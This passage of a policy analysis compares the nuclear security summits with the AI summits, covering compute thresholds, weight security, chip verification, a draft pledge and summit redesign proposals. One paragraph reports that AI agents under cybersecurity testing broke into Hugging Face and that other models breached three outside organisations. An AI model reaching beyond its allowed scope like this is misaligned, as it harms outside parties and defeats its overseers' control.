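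Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show which policies will fail. That is a fair defence, but the objections matter to different degrees for a summit and an inspectorate. The difficulty of inspecting software is a serious problem for an "IAEA for AI" but a smaller one for summits like the nuclear ones, which never had inspectors. Rivalry is a bigger problem for summits, because a treaty with inspections can hold rivals to a bargain that neither would keep alone, whereas the nuclear pledges worked largely because each state gained by acting on its own.

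### Counting and removing

Highly enriched uranium has a fixed definition, but AI capability has no agreed unit of measurement. The usual substitute is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that by 2024, 10²⁶ operations had emerged as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. He explains that governments use compute because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

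The threshold has to rise as the technology advances. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2, and Belfield cites a forecast that another increase of that size is possible by 2030. A model trained on that scale would use 2,000 times as much compute as the threshold. Better algorithms could also produce dangerous models with less compute, and Belfield admits that his proposals would then be much less compelling.

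Removal is even harder. A company can withdraw a model, but its competitors may soon have an equivalent. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), anyone may have a copy, and nobody can recall them all. Hatz notes that even scholars who want AI chips controlled like uranium concede that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel.

This difference rules out the kind of pledge that produced the nuclear summits' clearest results. AI summits could still use the more common kind, on laws, training or reviews, which needed no unit of measurement, but nobody could establish what effects those pledges had at the nuclear summits.

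### Who can keep the promise

States own most weapons-usable nuclear material and license the companies that hold the rest, whereas competing private companies build frontier AI. A president can order a state institute to give up its uranium, but cannot promise what a private company will do unless a law or contract gives the government power over the company's decision. This was a problem for the European pledge on medical isotopes when a Dutch producer moved its own target date, and it would be a problem for most national pledges on AI.

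However, Belfield thinks international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's largest firms, fewer than the number of states that attended any nuclear summit. Governments that lack power over these companies can also acquire it by passing laws, as California did when it required large developers to write and follow a safety framework. A government with such a law could make a credible pledge about its companies.

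Companies can also make promises themselves. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes the AI summits as a key source of voluntary commitments. Experience since Seoul suggests that these commitments work when companies promise to publish a document, but much less well when they promise to stop.

### The price of holding back

Governments usually lost little by giving up surplus highly enriched uranium, but a company that delays a powerful model loses revenue and may lose its lead, and its government may fear losing a strategic advantage.

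Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. In this model, the race is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. Spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. A summit that persuaded everyone to spend more on safety research would therefore not necessarily make the race safer.

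The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of relying on promises of restraint that nobody checks. It has no formal system of inspections, and Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The Soviet government presumably expected a military advantage from cheating. A government that falsely claims to guard its uranium well gains nothing comparable and mostly endangers its own people, which is partly why the nuclear summits could manage without verification. A pledge to slow down AI would need verification, because a government could gain an advantage by secretly breaking it.

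Many useful measures would burden companies far less than a pause. Belfield points out that companies already assess risks when they plan a large training run, so sharing the assessment with a government would add little work. The same is true of reporting serious incidents. A company might worry about leaks or embarrassment, but it would not have to give up a product. Voluntary pledges are therefore more likely to succeed with these measures than with a pause.

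### Terrorists, rivals and the systems themselves

The nuclear summits concerned a threat from thieves and smugglers rather than from the participating governments, so leaders could discuss it without accusing one another. According to an essay published by CIRSD, a policy centre, states had a common interest because a catastrophe anywhere would affect the whole world, even though each state is responsible for its own nuclear security.

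The race among AI summit participants to develop the technology is part of the danger. Governments and companies that fear falling behind have a reason to cut testing short, so a serious discussion of the risk soon turns to what the United States and China are building. The nuclear summits avoided a similar argument by almost entirely excluding military material. An AI summit that excluded the most advanced models would leave out its main subject.

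Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz reviews, think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what stability in AI would mean. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

Critics often add that nothing has yet united governments on AI as the bombing of Hiroshima did on nuclear weapons. This is a weaker objection to using the summits as a precedent than to using the IAEA. Holgate admitted that most countries at the nuclear summits did not share the American fear of terrorism, but the pledges were easy enough to make anyway. More demanding pledges would need much stronger agreement about the threat.

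Like security staff at a nuclear site, AI developers have to watch for intruders and disloyal colleagues. They also have to watch the AI system itself because, unlike uranium, it can act. In July 2026, according to METR, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

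These incidents could still bring rivals together. No government benefits from a system its own developer cannot control, and the incident channel the United States announced with China in September 2026 suggests both see some value in discussing the problem. Hatz finds a precedent in the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the bomb gave proposals for international control a serious hearing. The most ambitious, the Baruch Plan, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

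### Remedies that experts still dispute

Officials in 2010 had a list of proven remedies for uranium, but nobody has one for AI. Backovsky and Bryson defend the nuclear comparison in *Going Nuclear?*, but they acknowledge the argument that routes to a nuclear disaster are much easier to identify than routes to an AI disaster.

Belfield also grants that scientists have not reached a consensus and that the risks of future models are less clear than those of current ones. He argues that independent testing will supply the evidence. Tests can measure, for instance, how much a model would help someone plan a cyberattack. But testing alone cannot show how to make a more capable system behave reliably, so people could still disagree about how to reduce the risks even if better evidence settled how serious they are.

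Procedures are a safer subject for AI summits than outcomes. A government can promise to test a model before its release and publish the results, but if it promises that the model will be safe, nobody will know what would count as keeping that promise.

Even a proven safeguard may be hard to share. In a 2024 study that Hatz summarises, Ding examined American cooperation on nuclear safety and security with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more closely the two sides had to work together and the more they had to trust each other, because each risked exposing secrets. Sharing a method for controlling an advanced AI model could likewise reveal much about how the developer built it.

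### Chips and data centres

Developers need physical infrastructure to make AI, which is the best reply to the claim that AI is intangible. Backovsky and Bryson stress that all computation is physical and needs space, energy and equipment. They compare the protection this infrastructure requires to what a nuclear power plant needs. American export controls on advanced chips already resemble the controls on some nuclear equipment.

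According to Belfield, each of the specialised goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses, so it would be difficult to hide.

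An observer can see a building but not what its computers are doing, though there are proposals for checking. Belfield describes one in which an auditor would send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work.

Unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would have more trouble detecting a hidden stock. Controlling chips does nothing to contain a model whose weights are already public. Belfield's argument also assumes that the best models will keep requiring enormous amounts of compute in one place.

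The concentration of chips would help others verify a summit pledge, but it gives nobody a reason to make one. Research reactors had HEU they no longer needed, whereas AI companies want more chips than they can get. Belfield would use that demand as leverage by letting only countries with approved regulation import the most advanced chips. This is closer to export control than to the summits' method. Excluded countries could object that it locked in the leaders' advantage, as the Soviet Union did about the Baruch Plan.

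### Guarding weights as states guard uranium

Protecting model weights is the closest match to nuclear security. Training a frontier model takes a huge investment, but someone who steals the weights can run the model without repeating the training, just as a group that steals HEU does not have to enrich uranium itself. In both cases, securing a limited number of sites can prevent the theft.

Careful accounting can reveal that uranium is missing, but it can't detect the theft of an AI model's weights if the thief copies them and leaves the original in place. Nuclear material can also stay in a vault for years, whereas a company has to keep using its weights to serve customers. Protecting weights from theft achieves nothing if the developer publishes them.

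Guarding the weights would not protect the ideas behind them either. In a 2022 study that Hatz discusses, Ord examined how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that even security as strict as at Los Alamos would let key ideas about AI escape, leaving rival teams close behind. A capable rival might then build its own model, but a criminal group probably could not afford to. Weight security therefore protects better against criminals than against states.

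RAND, an American research organisation, has already defined five security levels for this protection, from SL1 to SL5. At SL3 a company could probably stop cybercrime groups and insiders, and the highest levels are meant to withstand states. Belfield suggests that governments use the AI summits to agree which level a model should have as it becomes more capable.

### A draft pledge

The companies in Seoul promised to put security measures for model weights in place, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A government could turn this into a pledge with an owner, a standard and a date. It might announce the following in Geneva in June 2027:

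> By the opening of the 2028 AI summit, every company in our country that holds the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will protect them at RAND level SL3. The head of our national cybersecurity agency is responsible for this. An independent assessor will test each company, and we will publish which ones passed.

The table compares this draft with the conditions that helped Ukraine keep its promise.

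| Condition | Does the draft meet it? |
|---|---|
| One owner with the power to act | Only if a law lets the agency give orders to companies |
| A clear target | Partly; the level is published, but an assessor has to judge whether a company meets it |
| A fixed date | Yes |
| An outside check | Partly; the assessor is independent of the companies but works for the government that made the pledge |
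| Help with the work | Possibly, from the country's own security services |
| Nothing to maintain afterwards | No; protection has to continue, and new models will need it too |
| Worth doing even if other countries do nothing | Yes, since it protects the company's own investment |

The draft is therefore much closer to the 2014 implementation pledge than to Ukraine's pledge. It improves on the 2014 text by naming a level and a deadline, but it still promises continuous protection, which can lapse soon after the assessment. The assessment is the only part a government can finish, so a more cautious government could pledge only to have every company tested by the 2028 summit and to publish the results, whatever they are.

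That would also provide a starting point. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company yet met SL3. His judgement is two years old, so a government that promised SL3 without a new assessment could not know how much work it had taken on.

Someone would also have to receive the results. The AI summits still have only an ad hoc secretariat, according to a July 2026 update to the memo by Velasco and colleagues. The pledge would therefore depend on the Emirati hosts to put progress reports on the agenda.

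Signing the draft would place no burden on most countries because they have no company above the threshold. Their signatures would mean as little as a promise to give up HEU from a country that had none. The pledge would matter mainly if the United States and China made it, and they would find SL3 much easier to discuss than the levels above it. Both governments want to stop the criminals and disloyal employees who are the thieves at SL3, but the likely thief at SL5 is another government, perhaps one at the same summit. Each country would still gain by protecting its own models to SL5, but would have little reason to help the other do so or to let the other's experts examine its defences.

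## Proposals to redesign summits, tested against the nuclear record

People who worked on or studied the nuclear summits disagree about whether the format would work elsewhere. Joan Rohlfing, the president of NTI, thought diplomats could use it for many other problems, while Tobey thought it had depended on unusual circumstances. *Nuclear Disarmament Summits* (Davenport, 2024) proposes a similar series on nuclear disarmament. Velasco and colleagues want to restructure the AI summits.

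### A general model or a lucky combination

In a 2016 essay for CIRSD, Rohlfing argued that the joint pledge was the invention most worth copying. A joint pledge lets a small group test an idea years before everyone would agree to it.

She suggested that groups of states could pledge deep cuts in carbon emissions or joint research on renewable energy, and report on their progress at later conferences. She also suggested that members of the Conference on Disarmament could announce joint work on verification at their annual meetings without waiting to agree on a treaty. The Conference is a negotiating body in Geneva whose consensus rule has blocked any new treaty since 1996.

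Emissions are a difficult example for her case because Tobey lists them among the fields where a state can lose by acting alone. Research on renewable energy is an easier example, since a country can benefit from it even if others do nothing. The format probably suits such measures in any field.

Rohlfing also answers critics who say that joint pledges leave protection uneven, even though a single theft could be enough for a bomb. She accepts that states also need common rules, such as the amended Convention. But governments had finished that text before the summits began, and leaders at the AI summits have no comparable treaty to promote.

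Russia's boycott did not change her mind. She points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty began without France and China, which joined decades later. AI companies release new models every few months, so a standard that the United States or China joined decades late would be of little use.

Tobey says three things came together in 2010: an urgent danger to every country, a newly elected and exceptionally popular American president who cared about it, and a list of useful actions that governments could take at once. Of these three, the AI summits have at best the urgent danger.

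He still expected other diplomats to copy parts of the format, including pledges, progress reports and a contact group that continues after the meetings end. He thought the Contact Group might be one of the summits' most important lasting results if senior American diplomats kept supporting it. The group was floundering within four years, which fits his warning that pledges would probably achieve less without leaders who needed something to announce.

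### What governments learned

Amandeep Singh Gill defends the summits on different grounds, as a forum where governments learned. He worked on them as a sherpa for India, according to *Learning Lessons From the Nuclear Security Summit Process*, Sethi's (2020) review of his book. The World Economic Forum's *Amandeep Singh Gill* records that he headed the Indian foreign ministry's disarmament division from 2013 to 2016 and then became ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. The UN Secretary-General appointed him envoy on technology in June 2022, according to GESDA's *Amandeep Singh Gill*, and his title later changed to Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

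Gill (2020) argues in *Conclusion* that without the summits, experts would have gone on learning slowly through the IAEA General Conference and its resolutions on nuclear security. A summit every two years forced governments to bring new ideas, made leaders deal with technical detail, and brought experts from different disciplines together in the sherpas' teams.

Gill judges whether a summit produced learning by four signs, which Sethi lists: a government abandons a position, adjusts its policy to reach a compromise, helps develop a new shared idea, or puts a compromise into practice. Gill also records what governments failed to learn. This is a harder test than counting participants or training courses. India's decision in 2016 to join the implementation pledge would count as learning under this test, since India had refused two years earlier. Gill has inside knowledge of that case, but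 he is also assessing work in which he took part.

Much of what was learned probably stayed with individuals, since by 2018 officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. To keep what it has learned, a government has to write it into a law, a budget or an official's duties.

Gill's argument may still apply better to AI than to uranium, because the remedies for AI are less settled. A summit that changed governments' minds about the evidence would be useful even if it produced few pledges.

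### Summits for nuclear disarmament

The idea of reusing the summit format for disarmament predates Davenport's 2024 proposal. In 2013, former American officials Henry Kissinger, Sam Nunn, William Perry and George Shultz suggested that the nuclear security summits could be a model for joint work on disarmament. The Arms Control Association began developing the idea in 2015.

Davenport thinks the existing forums fail because they depend on consensus, have the wrong members and rarely involve leaders. In August 2022, Russia alone blocked the final document of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined that treaty, so its meetings cannot easily include them.

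She would keep most of the format of the Nuclear Security Summits. Leaders from a selected group of states would adopt a general communiqué, announce national and joint pledges, and report on them at the next summit. A state might pledge to publish the number of its warheads, stop adding to them, or pay to clean up a former test site. Nuclear-armed states might jointly pledge that only humans, not AI systems, would decide to use nuclear weapons.

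Her changes respond to problems in the original series:

- The UN Secretary-General or a group of states without nuclear weapons would convene the summits, so that Russia and China could not dismiss them as an American project.
- States would report on a common form.
- Participants would invite outsiders to some of their workshops and exercises.
- The series would end after three summits, held every two to three years.

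The nuclear record supports the proposal for a common reporting form. States that joined the pledge on nuclear smuggling had to report what they had done since the previous summit, and every one of them reported something specific. The organisers published a list of each country's actions. Getting all states to accept such a form would be harder, because governments rejected a common template before the Seoul summit.

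Having a UN Secretary-General convene the summit is riskier. It could make the meeting look fairer, but a Secretary-General would probably not attract reluctant leaders as Obama did in 2010.

Davenport also gives new evidence that exclusivity did damage. Participants published eleven joint pledges as IAEA circulars, but by mid-2021 ten of the pledges had gained only one to three new signatories each. Most of these new signatories had attended the summits, with Luxembourg and Slovenia the main exceptions. The Contact Group gained eight new members, five of them from outside the summits. Rafael Grossi, then a senior IAEA official, explained in 2016 that uninvited states objected to "instructions from a club of 53 nations."

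The subject of disarmament is a bigger obstacle than the choice of participants. A country that gives up warheads before its rivals may feel less safe, and in 2016 several nuclear-armed states refused to sign even a mild statement about protecting their military nuclear material. Davenport's less demanding suggestions, such as cleaning up test sites or funding research on verification, therefore have better prospects than a limit on warheads.

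No government is known to have taken up the proposal. The Arms Control Association was still looking for "productive formats" for disarmament diplomacy, according to the programme for its 2026 annual meeting (Arms Control Association, 2026). Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the annual summit of Pacific economies, and nuclear weapons were on the agenda. China has refused three-way arms negotiations since 2019, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026).

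The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be compelled to comply with their decisions, according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump says deal on denuclearisation 'hard to do psychologically'*. With three participants and no individual pledges, the meeting had little in common with Davenport's design. It was closer to the summit Sethi called for in 2020, where the major nuclear powers would discuss the risk of war by mistake.

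### Two tracks for the AI summits

In a memo written before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues judged the first two meetings a success and wanted the series to keep its focus on the most capable AI systems. The memo has thirty authors, not all of whom agree with every recommendation. Later hosts moved away from the focus on the most capable systems, so a future host would have to restore it.

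The memo's main proposal is to divide each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance and safety of advanced AI. Members would qualify through their AI capabilities, authority over leading developers, experts or regulation. The tentative list of members has fifteen countries and the European Union, and includes the United States and China but not Russia. In Track 2, a wider group of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public, with an agenda set by the host.

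The nuclear record supports a narrow core. Sethi attributes much of the summits' success to Washington's insistence on excluding disarmament and other disputes. With such a core, countries with no frontier developer would also have less reason to make empty promises about frontier models.

The same record is a reason to worry about the guest list. Sixteen members would be an even smaller club than the fifty-three Grossi mentioned. Other countries in Track 2 would have no say over Track 1's texts and could later resist them at the United Nations. Track 1 could reduce this risk by working on standards that any country can help revise, or by consulting Track 2 before adopting anything.

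Fixed membership would also stop hosts from using invitations to pressure countries, as American officials did with Ukraine and Belarus. Velasco and colleagues want to review the membership criteria periodically, but they do not make a country's seat depend on keeping its earlier promises.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's newer proposal goes further in dividing the subjects, by handling severe risks in separate channels outside the summits. The nuclear record supports using small groups for sensitive matters. But the end of the Global Initiative suggests that a channel between two rivals, such as the new dialogue between the United States and China, can fail when relations between them break down.

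### Hosts, staff and meetings between summits

Under the redesign, Track 1 members would bid to host a summit. The group would choose the host two years ahead, and the role would rotate between regions. The past, current and next hosts would plan together as a "troika". A committee of Track 1 members would maintain a multi-year plan, but each host would have the final say on what its own summit produced.

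Selecting hosts early would leave more time to prepare, and the long negotiations before the nuclear summits suggest that this matters. Limiting the choice to Track 1 is less sensible. The memo favors neutral venues, yet Switzerland is not on its tentative list and could not have bid for the 2027 summit under that limit. The nuclear summits in South Korea and the Netherlands show that a host can be useful without being a major power in the field.

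The nuclear summits offer little support for relying on a troika. Their continuity came mainly from the American officials who ran the first summit and stayed involved afterwards. When the organisers gave past hosts a special role in preparing the 2016 summit, Russia cited this as a reason to stay away. The troika for the 2027 meeting would be India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, so the committee, which would include the United States and China, would matter more.

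Velasco and colleagues also want a small, semi-permanent staff that would serve several hosts. They decided against a full secretariat because it would need money and long negotiations, and countries might distrust the organisation that housed it. The OECD could house it, for example, but China is not a member.

The failure of the Contact Group, which had no staff or budget, is a good argument for such a team. However, the IAEA's conferences showed that staff cannot replace political interest, so although a small team could remind ministries of their promises, leaders would still have to make the ministries keep them.

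The nuclear summits strongly support the last element, a meeting of officials and ministers between the annual AI summits to discuss the latest science, prepare the next summit and check progress on earlier commitments. Rohlfing writes that leaders spent only a few hours together on nuclear security in 2016, and that the sherpas did most of the negotiating beforehand. The interim meetings would need people with the sherpas' authority over their own ministries, because technical experts could assess a safety test but could not promise that a government would require one.

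### Companies as members

The memo suggests that companies might join Track 1 alongside governments, or attend as observers if only countries can be members. It argues that companies bring technical knowledge and are more likely to carry out agreements they helped to make. Two of its authors work for Google DeepMind, which could gain a seat under this plan.

The nuclear summits never tested either arrangement. Their nearest equivalent was the industry summits held alongside the leaders' meetings, which drew corporate representatives from about 35 countries. Tobey reports that in 2016 the industry participants promised to protect all their nuclear and radioactive material at least to IAEA standards. But they met separately from the leaders, and the usual totals of summit pledges count only governments, so their promise is weak evidence of what companies would do as members.

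The nuclear record shows two relevant problems. A government's promise can fail when a company has to do the work, as happened with medical isotopes in the Netherlands. Participants that report on their own performance can also choose what to mention. Making companies full members might ease the first problem, since they would make the promise themselves. It would worsen the second if companies also helped decide what everyone had to report.

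Observer status seems the safer choice. Companies could explain their plans and answer questions, while governments kept control of the agenda and the final texts. Governments might still protect their own companies from criticism, so independent experts would have to ask some of the questions.

### Pledges, reports and an end date

Only the disarmament proposal combines national pledges with regular reports and a planned end.

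| Proposal | Pledges by governments | Progress reports | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pledges in other fields | Yes, by groups of states | Yes, at later conferences | None |
| Nuclear security beside the G20 | Further actions ordered by leaders | Leaders assess progress every four years | None |
| Disarmament summits | Yes, national and joint | Yes, on a common form | After three summits |
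| Two-track AI summits | No regular system | Interim meetings check earlier commitments | None |

The second row is Tobey's own recommendation. He hoped that meeting only every four years would avoid summit fatigue while keeping leaders responsible.

For the AI summits, the lack of national pledges is a more serious gap than the lack of an end date. Interim meetings could check what governments had done only if each government had first said what it intended to do. Velasco and colleagues could add pledges without changing the rest of their design by asking every member of Track 1 to make one dated pledge and report on it a year later.

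Davenport hopes that a limit of three summits would reassure outsiders that the leaders did not intend to replace existing bodies. The nuclear summits only weakly support this hope, because uninvited states still objected to their results after the series had ended. But the organisers had not fixed the number of meetings at the start, so outsiders had little reason to trust that the series was temporary.
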